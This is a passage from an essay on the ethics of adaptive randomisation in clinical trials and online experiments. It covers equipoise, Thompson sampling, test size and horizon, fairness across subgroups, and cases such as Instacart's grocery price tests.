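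Sim also argues that adaptive allocation does badly even by the standards of collective ethics, because it may need a larger trial and so put more people on the worse arm. This is true of some allocation rules but not others, as the comparisons at equal power showed. Sim's main argument applies only to people who think early results already make one treatment the wrong choice, and whether they do is a dispute about equipoise.

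The usual reply is that adaptive allocation is a compromise between the two standards and is therefore "subject to attack from either side", a phrase Robertson and colleagues quote. We can calculate the size of the compromise for the ninth person in the earlier example of Thompson sampling, where A had 3 successes in 4 and B had 1 in 4. On that evidence, the ninth person has a 67% chance of success with A and 33% with B. Their overall chance is 50% if a coin toss decides the treatment, 63% under Thompson sampling, and 67% if a doctor just prescribes A. Equal randomisation therefore lowers the ninth person's chance of success by 17 percentage points for the sake of research, and Thompson sampling lowers it by about 3.

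This is a better deal for that particular person before the draw, not only for the average patient. Sim is right that it falls short of individual ethics as Lellouch and Schwartz defined it, because their definition allows no sacrifice. But equal randomisation seems to fall further short, since it offers the ninth person a worse deal. Sim replies that early results may be too weak to show that anyone got the worse treatment, and that investigators who find convincing evidence at a planned interim analysis can stop the trial or drop an arm, which protects all later patients instead of most of them. Adaptive trials can do that too. Sim also argues that individual ethics is mostly the wrong standard for a trial. If so, we have to ask how much loss the knowledge justifies, and that depends on how many people will use it.

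### The horizon and the best size of a test

The idea of a horizon, which includes people both inside and outside the experiment, goes back at least to the statistician F. J. Anscombe's *Sequential Medical Trials* (1963). For coronary artery disease, nearly everyone in the horizon is outside any one trial, while for a rare childhood cancer, many may be inside it. An epidemic can also have a short horizon, because the epidemic may end soon after the trial. Robertson and colleagues complain that trial designers almost never consider any of this.

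A simple model gives the best size for an equally randomised test. Suppose that *n* people try each of two arms, and that everyone else in a horizon of *N* people then gets whichever arm did better. The arms differ in their average outcome by an unknown amount *d*. Individual outcomes have a standard deviation of *s*. Before the test, beliefs about *d* follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of *t*, so a large *t* means that a big difference would be no surprise. People then lose out at two points:

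1. During the test, *n* people get the worse arm and each loses |*d*|. The expected loss is *n*·E|*d*|, where E|*d*| = *t*√(2/π).
2. After the test, everyone may get the wrong arm. The measured difference has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*), so a mistake is likely only if *d* is small compared with that. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by |*d*| and averaging over the plausible values of *d* gives a loss per person of about *f*(0)·*s*²/*n*. Here *f*(0) = 1/(*t*√(2π)) is the height of the belief curve at zero.

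The total expected loss is therefore about

*n*·E|*d*| + *N*·*f*(0)·*s*²/*n*.

The first term grows with *n* and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which happens at

*n*\* = (*s*/*t*)·√(*N*/2).

This approximation assumes that *N* is much larger than *n*. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) derives an exact formula for the same problem. The formula gives nearly the same test size when the horizon is large, but a much smaller one when the horizon is small.

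For a yes/no outcome with a success rate near 50%, *s* is 0.5. If *t* is 0.05, the arms differ by four percentage points on average. The last two columns of the table use these values to give the expected number of successes lost, compared with giving everyone the better arm from the start.

| Horizon | People per arm (approximate) | People per arm (exact) | Share of everyone in the test (exact) | Loss with the best equal test | Loss if someone picks an arm blindly |
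|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 224 | 119 | 24% | 11 | 20 |
| 100 million | 70,700 | 70,600 | 0.14% | 5,600 | 2 million |

The approximation would put 45% of the smaller horizon of 1,000 people into the test, nearly twice the right share. But both formulas show the same contrast between small and large horizons. With 1,000 people, the best equal test still loses more than half as many successes as a blind choice would, so a rule that improves people's odds during the test has room to reduce that loss. With 100 million, the best equal test loses less than 0.3% of the successes that a blind choice would lose. Even a perfect adaptive rule could save only about one success per 18,000 people, though that still adds up to thousands of successes.

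So adaptive allocation can benefit each person most when the horizon is short. A platform with many millions of users can usually learn what it wants to know from a tiny fraction of them, so it can seldom claim that it had to expose a large share.

Companies may be testing on more people than is most profitable for them. Feit and Berman used 2,101 past website tests to estimate how much versions of a page tend to differ. For a site expecting 100,000 visitors, the most profitable test shows each of two versions to 2,284 people. A conventional significance test requires 18,468 people per version and yields 476 fewer clicks overall, because so many visitors see the worse page. Thompson sampling yields 136 more clicks than the smaller test, out of nearly 70,000.

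The one good reason operators do have for running large tests is that mature products improve in tiny steps. If *t* is 0.001, so that versions differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average, the exact formula gives 3.2 million people per arm, and the two arms together make up about 6% of a horizon of 100 million. People on the worse arm then lose very little on average, at least in the outcome the test measures. A horizon can also be shorter than the user count suggests. Cursor replaces its Tab model every couple of hours, so later users benefit from comparing two versions only if the lesson carries over to the next version.

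The formula is purely collective ethics, since it counts a loss to a test subject the same as a loss to anyone else. Someone who thinks a loss is worse when an experimenter imposes it can multiply the first term by a weight *w*, which divides the best test size by √*w*. Counting subjects' losses four times as heavily therefore only halves the test size. Strict individual ethics amounts to an infinite weight, so it allows no test.

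### Early and late subjects

In the leukaemia trial described earlier, the first patients were far more likely than later ones to get a drug combination that turned out to look poor, because they fell ill sooner. The clinical researcher Saxman (2015), in *Ethical Considerations for Outcome‐adaptive Trial Designs*, regards this sort of inequality as built into the method and worries that patients who see it will feel unjustly treated.

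Christopher Palmer, who defends adaptive designs, answers that this is simply medical progress, which means treating tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim objects that nobody decides when a patient falls ill relative to a medical advance, whereas investigators choose how the odds will change during a trial and have to justify that choice.

Sim then considers a defence based on what the philosopher John Rawls called pure procedural justice, in which whatever a fair procedure produces is fair, with no separate test of the result. Adaptive allocation seems to qualify, because it applies one rule to everyone and uses all the evidence available when each person arrives. Sim still thinks the unequal results need their own justification. Letting people choose when to enrol doesn't provide one, because patients can wait for better odds only if others enrol first, and the sickest often can't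 wait.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because a fixed trial has the same inequality in a harsher form. As Daryl Pullman and Xikui Wang point out, the last patient in an equally randomised trial has a 50% chance of getting the better treatment, while the first patient treated after it ends has a much higher one. Adaptive allocation makes that increase gradual. Early subjects start with about the same odds in either design, so worsening the late subjects' odds would not help the early ones. The exception is a trial in which misleading early results shift the odds towards the worse treatment, leaving people in the middle of the trial worse off than under equal randomisation.

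Most users of an online product use it both before and after the system has learned from them. Someone who gets a bad suggestion this morning may get a better one this afternoon because of it. A patient who dies in the first month of a trial cannot benefit in this way. The people who gain least are those who try the product once and leave, perhaps because the version they saw was bad.

### People in many experiments at once

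When a company runs as many experiments as YouTube does, one viewer may be in dozens of them. This could spread the burdens more fairly. A person who enters 100 independent two-arm tests with even odds gets the worse arm in 50 of them on average, and about 96% of people get it between 40 and 60 times. Few patients are in enough trials for their luck to even out.

It works only if the assignments are independent and the losses are of similar size. Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If each losing version makes the product 0.1% worse in some respect, every test might pass its guardrails, yet a user on 50 losing versions would have a product about 5% worse. To detect this, someone would have to compare users by the total number of experiments they are in, or keep a group of users out of all experiments.

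### Groups with a different best arm

Adaptive allocation can leave a minority worse off than equal randomisation would. Suppose that 80% of users do ten points better with version A, and the other 20% do ten points better with version B. A leads by six points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), so a rule based only on the overall result assigns more and more users to A. Members of the minority end up with almost no chance of getting B, when equal randomisation would have given them an even chance.

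If the operator knows who belongs to which group, it can run the allocation separately in each. But it may still set a lower standard of accuracy for small groups. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments*, some of whom work at Kuaishou, start from a standard that weights each group's chance of ending up with the wrong arm by the group's size:

Σ (share of group) × (chance of a wrong choice for group) ≤ δ.

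If δ is 5%, a group that makes up 2% of the population could get the wrong arm every time without breaking this limit.

Gan and colleagues add a rule that every arm must get a minimum share of each group. In simulations, their method needed fewer people than existing ones and reduced fairness violations by 4.95%. The minimum share ensures that every arm is tested in small groups, but it doesn't limit a small group's chance of a wrong final choice. It also keeps sending some members of the group to arms that are doing badly. A separate error limit for each group would be more direct, but slow. If a test needs 400 people from a group that makes up 2% of visitors, about 20,000 visitors must arrive before the test can finish.

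A gap between groups can also narrow because both groups do worse. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) describes simulations of an adaptive tutor that sets the difficulty of each learner's material. Without exploration, the stronger group ended with an ability score of 0.922 and the weaker group with 0.884. Thompson sampling roughly halved the gap by giving both groups easier material, but their scores fell to 0.856 and 0.836.

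### Sharing out the exploration

Even if everyone ends up with the right arm, one group may have done all the exploring needed to find it. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) analyses a case with two groups and three arms. Both groups can use arm 1, but each also has a better arm of its own. Someone has to try arm 1 often enough to establish that it is worse.

Suppose arm 1 succeeds 50% of the time, group A's own arm 55% and group B's own arm 70%, and the last two rates are already known. The number of tries needed to tell two arms apart is proportional to one over the square of the gap between their success rates. If B alone needs 100 tries of arm 1, A alone needs about 1,600. A then loses 5% of 1,600, or 80 successes, and B loses 20% of 100, or 20.

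If the groups share their data, B can learn all it needs to know from A's 1,600 tries. The total loss is smallest when A does all of the exploring, because each member of A who tries arm 1 loses less than a member of B would. But then A gains nothing from sharing, while B avoids its entire loss. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, every rule that minimises the total loss in the long run is unfair in this way.

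Their remedy comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. They choose the division that maximises the sum of the logarithms of each group's gain compared with acting alone. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every group must gain something.

| Arrangement | Successes A loses | Successes B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Lowest total loss | 80 | 0 | 80 |
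| Nash's solution | 77.5 | 10 | 87.5 |

Under Nash's solution, B takes on 50 of the 1,600 tries. Baek and Farias describe the "price of fairness" as small. In their case study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients, their method balanced the gains across racial and age groups with only a small rise in total loss. In this invented example the trade is less attractive, because the two groups together lose 7.5 more successes so that A can lose 2.5 fewer. It might be better to let A explore and compensate its members in some other way.

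Individuals can also leave the exploring to others. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) considers a free rider who can watch other people's choices and results. Under fairly mild assumptions, the free rider's total loss never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the process runs, while someone learning alone keeps losing a little more. A user who opts out of every test but keeps the improved product is in much the same position. If many users did this, those who stayed in would carry more of the burden, and they might not be typical users.

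When people choose for themselves, too few may try uncertain options. If every driver picks the route that looks fastest, nobody tries the new road. Baek and Farias mention two approaches studied by economists and computer scientists. A platform can pay people to try the uncertain option, or it can control what they know so that following its recommendation still looks worthwhile. Payment is easier to defend because it compensates the person who takes the risk, while controlling information depends on users not seeing everything the platform knows.

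### Giving subjects a say in their odds

The economist Narita (2021), in *Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments*, proposes a way to favour subjects without waiting for results to come in. It uses two facts about each person: how much that person wants each treatment, and how much earlier data predict that it will help. The assignment then works like a market inside the experimenter's computer:

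1. Give every subject the same budget of artificial money.
2. Let each subject's budget buy chances of getting the treatments that this subject wants most.
3. Charge people less for a treatment that is likely to help them more.
4. Adjust the prices until demand matches the number of places on each treatment.
5. Mix in enough ordinary randomisation that everyone has some chance of every treatment.

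A random draw still decides what each person gets, and the experimenter knows everyone's odds, so the average effect can still be estimated without bias. Narita also proves that no other design with the same limits could do at least as well for every subject on both measures and better for someone. The budgets are artificial, so a rich subject can't outbid a poor one. Narita says nobody would prefer another subject's odds to their own, but this seems to hold only between people who face the same prices. Someone with a poor predicted benefit pays more for the same chance, and could well prefer the odds of a subject who pays less.

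Narita tested the idea by simulation, using data on 1,540 Kenyan households from an experiment that protected springs against contamination. Everyone's chance of getting a protected spring stayed between 20% and 80%. Compared with ordinary randomisation, the average value that households placed on what they got rose by 89%, and predicted child diarrhoea fell by a further 0.8 percentage points. The statistical evidence was slightly weaker, with a typical p-value of 0.04 instead of 0.03.

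Older designs give people with strong preferences the treatment they want and randomise only the rest. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022), which extends Narita's design to trials with several stages, says the results of those older designs apply only to people with mild preferences. Narita's design avoids this limitation but needs subjects to put numbers on their preferences. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) notes that related designs also rely on money or numerical ratings, and assume that people receive the treatment they are assigned.

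A platform often has plenty of data for predicting which users will respond to what. It would still have to ask users what they want, and predict what is good for them instead of what they will click on.

### Price tests on grocery shoppers

All of these schemes assume that subjects and later beneficiaries want the same thing. In a price test they don't.

In September 2025, volunteers filled identical grocery baskets from the same shops at the same time on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint study by Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union, analyses the 193 usable records out of 437. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for those items was on average 13% above the lowest. One basket from a Safeway in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93,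 depending on the shopper. Instacart told retailers on its website that shoppers didn't know they were in an experiment and that the price changes were "negligible".

Investigators in a drug trial want patients to recover, but a seller running a price test wants shoppers to pay more and keep buying. Instacart advertised that its pricing software could increase a shop's sales by 1% to 3% and its extra profit per sale by 2% to 5%. Feit and Berman show how to apply their formula to price tests, where it minimises the seller's lost profit and counts a shopper's overpayment as a gain. An adaptive rule with that goal would move more shoppers to a higher price whenever that price brought in more profit. After the test, everyone in the horizon might pay it.

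Instacart replied that the tests were short and random, that most customers saw the standard price, and that the results helped retailers keep essential items affordable. The last claim could be true, because a shop may learn that a lower price brings in more business. Groundwork Collaborative measured how far prices varied, not whether the tests raised them overall. At the Seattle store, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89, while 8% saw $3.99. That could be a surcharge for the majority or a discount for the rest. But a defence based on collective ethics needs evidence that shoppers as a whole benefited, and Instacart offered none in its reply.

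Random assignment also failed to balance high and low prices across each shopper's items. Instacart said it assigned customers to test groups by product category and location. If 15 items each had two possible prices, drawn independently, more than 32,000 combinations would be possible. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all the shoppers fell into seven groups. Shoppers in the same group had the same price for every item, and some groups paid more than others for most items.

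How much this matters depends on how long people stay in the same group. Groundwork Collaborative applied the average 7% spread in basket totals to a yearly grocery bill of $17,424 and estimated a difference of about $1,200 a year for a household of four. That figure compares a household that is always in the most expensive group with one that is always in the cheapest. If households were instead randomly reassigned each week to prices 3.5% above or below the average, a typical household would end the year only about $85 from the average. The study recorded one shopping session per person, so it can't show which case is closer to what happens in practice.

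The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender or income. Their sample was too small and unrepresentative to rule one out, but the finding is consistent with Instacart's statement that it used no personal data in the tests. Even if all shoppers were equally likely to be charged more, an extra $10 on a basket of groceries would be a greater burden for a poor household.

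Instacart ended the tests in December 2025. It had offered them to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers they had affected, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). McCarter's *FTC Investigates Instacart's Eversight AI Pricing Tool* reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about the pricing software. New York's attorney general made a similar demand the following month, saying the company may have broken a state law on disclosing the use of personal data in pricing, according to Reuters' *New York AG demands Instacart hand over information about price tests* (2026).

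Experiments on gig workers can put their income at risk. *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* (Weiss, 2024) describes research on platforms that connect freelancers with clients. The platforms tested different ways of scoring people's work, displaying their skills and letting them communicate with clients, and these changes affected workers' ratings and how much work they got. Workers noticed the constant changes but couldn't opt out or reach anyone to complain, and some came to see themselves as laboratory rats. Weiss reports that their income and well-being declined, though workers' own accounts can't establish how much of that the experiments caused. Unlike a shopper, who stops overpaying when a price test ends, a freelancer whose rating fell during a test may go on losing work afterward.

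## Equipoise and the permission to assign people at random

Even when the burdens of an experiment are shared fairly, imposing them still needs a justification. Doctors owe their patients good treatment, and choosing that treatment at random seems to conflict with this duty. The usual answer in medicine is that doctors may assign treatments at random when there is real uncertainty about which is better. Ethicists call this condition *equipoise*, and they have argued since the 1970s about who has to be uncertain and how evenly balanced the uncertainty must be.

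### One doctor's doubt or a profession's disagreement

The legal scholar Charles Fried introduced the idea of equipoise in 1974. He held that the individual investigator must be unsure which treatment is better for the patients in the trial. An investigator who is truly unsure does not knowingly harm anyone by assigning patients at random. The investigator's uncertainty is now called *theoretical equipoise*.

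In 1987 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued, against Fried, that the uncertainty required for a trial is the expert community's rather than the individual doctor's. Under his standard of *clinical equipoise*, investigators may randomise when there is "honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians" about which treatment is better. A doctor who prefers A may then enrol patients, because equally competent colleagues would give the same patients B. The trial must also be able to settle the disagreement. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025), a machine-learning paper on trial design, treats both conditions as the ethical basis of clinical trials.

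The philosopher London (2018), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, explains why Fried's version, theoretical equipoise, would cripple research. Many doctors once believed that high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant was the best treatment for end-stage breast cancer, while others thought it more likely to harm than help. If every doctor has a firm view, nobody is in theoretical equipoise and no trial can begin, although patients badly need one. Even if a trial did begin, the first few results would give an undecided doctor a preference, so it would have to stop long before it persuaded anyone else. Theoretical equipoise also permits pointless trials, since a doctor with solid evidence that two drugs are equally good has no preference between them and could go on randomising patients without learning anything.

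### Why adaptive allocation seems to defeat itself

Saxman, who objected to the unequal odds of early and late patients, also thinks adaptive allocation destroys its own justification. Such a trial may begin in equipoise, but "equipoise is disturbed as soon as data are available" and the odds start to move. The argument runs like this:

1. Doctors may not give a patient a treatment that they have good reason to think is worse than another available one.
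2. Drawing lots respects this rule only while the people running the trial have no such reason.
3. An adaptive trial lowers the odds of getting B because the results so far suggest that B is worse.
4. So the people running the trial now have a reason to think B is worse, and they have acted on it.
5. If it would be wrong to give someone B outright, it is also wrong to give them a 10% chance of B.
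6. Therefore nobody else may get B, and the trial has to end the first time it adapts.

Nardini (2014) similarly concludes in *The ethics of clinical trials* that adaptive allocation raises more ethical problems than it solves, because it is so hard to justify enrolling the patients who end up in the disfavoured arm.

Richard Royall, the statistician who said that the next patient should simply get A, had applied the same reasoning to the Boston trial of ECMO, the heart-lung machine for newborns, in a comment on *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Royall, 1989). The investigators stopped randomising after 19 babies, which helps to explain the final split of 10 to 29. Royall calculated that by then the chance that ECMO was the worse treatment was about 1%, even on assumptions that ignored earlier experience with conventional care. He did the same calculation for the ten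 babies he counted in the earlier Michigan trial and again got about 1%. He argued that if this figure made it wrong to randomise the twentieth baby in Boston, it had already made it wrong to randomise the first.

The Boston investigators could answer that their patients and methods differed from Michigan's. Royall replied that the same differences would have existed if Michigan had had a large control group, and that by the same logic Boston's results would be no use to doctors in Baltimore. His reply is good, but his 1% figure depends on treating the only Michigan baby who got conventional care as typical, and that baby was sicker than the others.

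The statistician Ronald Thisted, summarising Royall's 1991 paper, says Royall accepted "experimental" trials, run by investigators who are quite unsure which treatment is better, but rejected "demonstration" trials, run to convince other people. Thisted adds that Royall left out an important case, drugs that regulators haven't yet approved. Patients can't get such a drug outside a trial, but they have a 50% chance of getting it if they join one.

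If equipoise means that an individual investigator's mind is evenly balanced, the argument against adaptive allocation also works against equal randomisation. Results accumulate in a fixed trial too, and they would upset that balance if the investigators saw them. Fixed trials preserve theoretical equipoise mainly by keeping the results hidden, and it is hard to see why that should comfort a patient.

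### London's reply

Robertson and colleagues point out that the objection assumes that the odds express a single agent's beliefs and that equipoise requires those beliefs to be equally balanced. London rejects both assumptions. He accepts that a treatment too bad to give outright is too bad to include in a lottery, but he denies that early results show B to be that bad.

Suppose that, for a certain illness, some competent experts who know the evidence recommend treatment A, others recommend B and others C. A patient who happens to see a doctor who favors B will get B, and nobody thinks that doctor has done anything wrong. London argues that if it is permissible to give the patient B with certainty, it must also be permissible to give it with a probability of one half or one tenth. Any odds are acceptable as long as each treatment in the lottery has the support of some informed experts. London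 limits this claim to equipoise, and a trial with permissible odds can still be badly designed.

New results don't immediately change this, because experts start from different beliefs and need different amounts of evidence to change their minds. The table shows three invented experts responding to the earlier Thompson sampling example, in which A succeeded in 3 of 4 patients and B in 1 of 4. The last column assumes both treatments keep succeeding at the same rates. The first expert starts with no opinion. The second and third both start by expecting A to work 50% of the time and B 70%, but the second gives this belief the weight of 20 earlier patients on each treatment, and the third gives it the weight of 100.

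| Expert | Expected success with A and B at the start | After 8 patients | After 24 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 50%, 50% | 67%, 33% | 71%, 29% |
| Weakly favours B | 50%, 70% | 54%, 63% | 59%, 53% |
| Strongly favours B | 50%, 70% | 51%, 68% | 53%, 65% |

After eight patients, two of the three experts would still prescribe B. After 24, one still would, and at these rates it would take more than 80 patients to change that expert's mind. All three are being reasonable, because they are combining the same results with different experience.

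London suggests treating an adaptive trial's odds as a model of this process. In an ideal health system, the group of doctors favouring A would grow as the evidence for A grew, and a patient who picked a doctor at random would become more likely to get A. The odds represent that patient's chances, not anyone's opinion about which treatment is better.

Thompson sampling doesn't fit this attractive picture well. After eight patients, one of the three experts would choose A, while Thompson sampling gives A with a probability of 0.90. After 24 patients, two of them would, and the probability is 0.99. London does say that designers should build both enthusiasts and sceptics into the model, but a rule that did this would usually shift the odds much more slowly. Thompson sampling's odds are still permissible on London's view, since any odds are permissible while B has responsible supporters, but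 they need some other justification.

London also considers an objection that the statistician Leonard Savage credited to someone named Woodbury. If we average the experts' opinions, we get a kind of collective expert, who prefers A as soon as the average favors it even slightly. Assigning patients to B then seems, once again, like a doctor giving patients a treatment that the doctor believes is worse.

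London first answers that averaging experts' probabilities in this way gives absurd results, which no reasonable doctor would use to choose a treatment. Suppose one expert thinks there is an 80% chance that A is better and an 80% chance that today is hot in Beijing, and another puts both chances at 20%. Both know that the two questions are unrelated. The average is 50% for each question, but the average chance that A is better *and* Beijing is hot is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. Under the averaged probabilities, learning that Beijing is hot therefore raises the chance that A is better from 50% to 0.34/0.5 = 68%.

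This result counts only against simple averaging. Multiplying the opinions instead of adding them avoids the problem. London's other answer is stronger. Nothing obliges a doctor who favours B to defer to an average of everyone's opinions. If the trial stops when the average turns against B, that doctor will keep prescribing B, and nobody will learn from it. London adds that a profession whose members all change their minds at once will often settle on a wrong answer because of a chance result.

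He leaves open the hard question of when a shrinking minority stops being reasonable. Every version of clinical equipoise faces it, as he says, and minorities are sometimes right.

### What the reply does to the case for adapting

Sim finds London's argument about unequal odds persuasive but asks why, if it is right, anyone should change the odds during a trial. He distinguishes two readings of equipoise. On the first, promising results for A disturb equipoise at once and create a duty to shift patients towards A. That duty is a strong reason to adapt, but it also seems to forbid assigning anyone to B, which is the self-defeat objection. On London's reading, equipoise lasts until the evidence is strong enough to convince the profession. Until then, investigators may keep assigning patients to B, but they seem to have no reason to assign fewer.

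Hey (2019) argues in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* that if experts are and should be uncertain which arm is better, nobody gains or loses by being assigned to one arm instead of the other. He concludes that investigators shouldn't advertise adaptive allocation as a benefit to participants, though it may still help the research system as a whole. In 2015, he and Jonathan Kimmelman argued that adaptive allocation lacks its supposed ethical advantage in trials with two arms.

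Hey's conclusion seems too strong. Clinical equipoise means that each treatment is a reasonable choice, and reasonable choices can differ in how likely they are to work. All three experts in the table think better of A after eight patients than before, including the two who still prefer B. A patient with no other information would have some reason to want A. So evidence can justify giving patients a higher chance of being assigned A without ruling B out.

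Sim demands a clear and non-arbitrary line between these two levels of evidence. Clinical equipoise supplies one, at least in principle, since B is ruled out when no informed and responsible group of experts would still prescribe it. Bothwell and Kesselheim (2017), in *The Real‐World Ethics of Adaptive‐Design Clinical Trials*, also treat clinical equipoise as the useful standard for adaptive trials and theoretical equipoise as an unreliable one. Investigators can estimate beforehand how much evidence would convince the doubters, and Baas and colleagues say that every trial must specify what will count as a sufficient reduction in uncertainty. Adaptive allocation is therefore not self-defeating, but its defenders have to make a modest claim about what early results show. If they tell patients that the trial has already established which arm is better, Royall's objection applies in full.

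### The dispute in 2026

The argument flared up again in the journal *Clinical Trials* in 2026. In a commentary on the article that came out of the Cambridge workshop, the statistician Colin Begg called response-adaptive randomisation "explicitly unethical". Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, understand him to assume that equipoise requires the medical community to be split exactly 50/50, and they give three reasons why it doesn't:

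- A trial can be valuable when no expert is uncertain at all, because it can settle a dispute between experts who are each sure of opposite things.
- Experts are rarely divided equally, either when a trial begins or as its results come in.
- An equal split would make it unethical to randomise patients to a treatment that 40% of experts prefer, even though those experts may give it to their own patients with certainty.

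The third reason is London's argument again, and London co-wrote the rejoinder. The argument fully answers the objection that unequal odds are wrong in themselves, but it doesn't directly answer Saxman, who objects to investigators moving the odds because they think one arm is worse. Answering that objection also requires the claim that early results can favour A without discrediting B.

Kimmelman (2026), in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, seems at first to take the other side, although he had signed the original workshop article. He thinks a trial should wait until expert opinion is roughly evenly split, because that is when each patient's participation teaches the most. He calls this "moral efficiency". Information theory supports the general idea. The uncertainty in a yes/no question, measured in bits, is

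*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of a yes. It is largest, at 1 bit, when *p* is 0.5. If we let the share of experts who favour A stand in for *p*, a 60/40 split still gives 0.97 bits, and even a 90/10 split gives 0.47. So Kimmelman has a good reason for not running trials when nearly everyone agrees, but hardly any reason to prefer 50/50 to 60/40. The two positions are compatible, because Baas and colleagues are asking when a trial is permissible and Kimmelman is asking when it is most worth running.

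The 50/50 reading is still common. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) makes the same point about information, but then says that Freedman's clinical equipoise implies a probability of 0.5. It cites a definition based on the individual investigator's uncertainty, which is the idea Freedman wanted to replace. Ethics boards are also unsure. In the survey *Heterogeneous perception of the ethical legitimacy of unbalanced randomization*, 148 board members rated their agreement that unequal odds respect equipoise, from 0 (total disagreement) to 10 (total agreement). The average was 4.5, and even the group most favourable to unequal odds averaged 5.5. A company that asked such a board to review an adaptive experiment might get a different answer depending on which members reviewed it.

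### Judging the risk instead of the uncertainty

Some ethicists think equipoise is the wrong test. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argue that investigators are not acting as participants' doctors and so don't owe them the best treatment. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2026) describes the two requirements that Miller and Brody would put in place of equipoise. Investigators must not expose participants to excessive risk for the sake of science, and participants must understand that they are volunteering for an experiment instead of receiving personal care.

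Critics reply that people disagree about which risks are excessive, that patients often mistake a trial for treatment, and that the rule might permit care below the accepted standard. The rule also relies on a separation between research and care that is breaking down in cancer medicine, where leading professional groups now recommend trials as part of treatment. Software often has no such separation. When a pupil opens a tutoring app to learn algebra, the same screen delivers both the lesson and the experiment.

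A more precise alternative is the *net-risks test*, which the bioethicist David Wendler proposed with Miller in 2007. For each thing that an experiment does to a participant, reviewers work through these steps:

1. Compare its risks and benefits for the participant with those of the available alternatives.
2. If it is at least as good as the alternatives, accept it.
3. If it is worse, treat the shortfall as a net risk and reduce it as far as possible.
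4. Allow whatever net risk remains only if it is below an acceptable limit and the knowledge gained is valuable enough to justify it.

Wendler and Miller designed the net-risks test partly to replace an approach by the ethicist Charles Weijer. Weijer requires clinical equipoise for the parts of a study that are meant to treat people, and a reasonable balance between risk and knowledge for everything else, such as extra blood tests. The net-risks test uses one standard for both.

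The self-defeat objection does not apply to the net-risks test, because the test allows investigators to use B even if they believe it is somewhat worse, provided the loss is small and the knowledge gained justifies it. The test also somewhat favours adaptive allocation, because Thompson sampling lowered the ninth person's chance of success by only about 3 percentage points in the earlier example, much less than equal randomisation did.

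However, that 3-point figure is an average taken before the draw, and someone who draws B loses 33 points. Heynemann and colleagues describe work by Søren Holm and colleagues, who want reviewers to consider this "randomisation risk", the risk of being assigned to an arm that is known or suspected to be inferior. They want that risk to stay below a limit that a person could reasonably consent to. This is a sensible addition, because otherwise an experimenter could make almost any harm look acceptable by imposing it on few enough people.

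London objects to abandoning equipoise too quickly. He says that even if research ultimately depends on participants' altruism, investigators shouldn't demand more altruism than they need. Heynemann and colleagues would keep equipoise for conventional trials and add the risk-based tests where its status is unclear. *What do we talk about when we talk about "equipoise"?*, a set of interviews with people involved in clinical research, leaves open whether a different framework should replace equipoise.

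### What an algorithm is uncertain about

An allocation algorithm that runs on its own has, at best, something like theoretical equipoise, and it loses this faster than any doctor would. With no earlier data, Thompson sampling gives the first user A or B with equal probability. If that user gets A, the probability that A is better rises to 67% after a good response or falls to 33% after a bad one, so the equal balance ends after one person. An investigator in a fixed trial can stay in doubt by not looking at the results, but an adaptive algorithm has to use them to assign later users.

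An allocation algorithm also measures uncertainty about the wrong question. Heynemann and colleagues take from the philosopher Fred Gifford a distinction between asking whether one treatment causes a certain outcome more often than another and asking whether it is better for these patients. They think equipoise should concern the broader question, but the algorithm deals only with the narrower one. It might be completely uncertain whether a false claim that stock is running out will sell more shoes than an honest description, but that uncertainty about sales gives nobody permission to lie to shoppers.

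Someone else would have to judge what is good for users, and in Kuaishou's A/B Agent neither the AI judges nor the human reviewers did.

Agents that write their own variants make equipoise harder to confirm. Heynemann and colleagues ask whether someone should confirm equipoise again when a long-running medical trial adds an arm, and who should do it. Such trials add arms occasionally, whereas A/B Agent wrote a new strategy every day or two. Experts' agreement that the first few variants were reasonable would not have covered the next hundred.

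### Whose disagreement could count

London's argument works because society already trusts doctors to treat patients. When doctors disagree about which treatment is best, their disagreement shows that a responsible person acting for the patient might choose any of the treatments they favor. Whoever takes the doctors' place in software would need to know the subject matter and act for the user. It would also help if they had nothing to gain from the experiment's result.

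Product designers know a lot and disagree constantly, but usually about what users will click on or pay for, and their employer benefits from the answer. Engineers can sincerely disagree about whether a warm or a brisk chatbot will retain more users without being in clinical equipoise. Psychologists come much closer to it when they argue over whether a warm tone comforts lonely people or makes them more isolated.

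The equipoise that matters could be the users' own. Nardini suggests that patients' equipoise may matter as much as experts' for some conditions, since hardly anyone is indifferent between major surgery and a pill. Most people can say whether they like a chatbot's tone. If some prefer it warm and others brisk, they differ in taste, and letting them choose the tone in a settings menu would serve them better than assigning it at random. Random assignment makes more sense for effects that users can't judge for themselves, such as whether a flattering chatbot leads them to make worse decisions.

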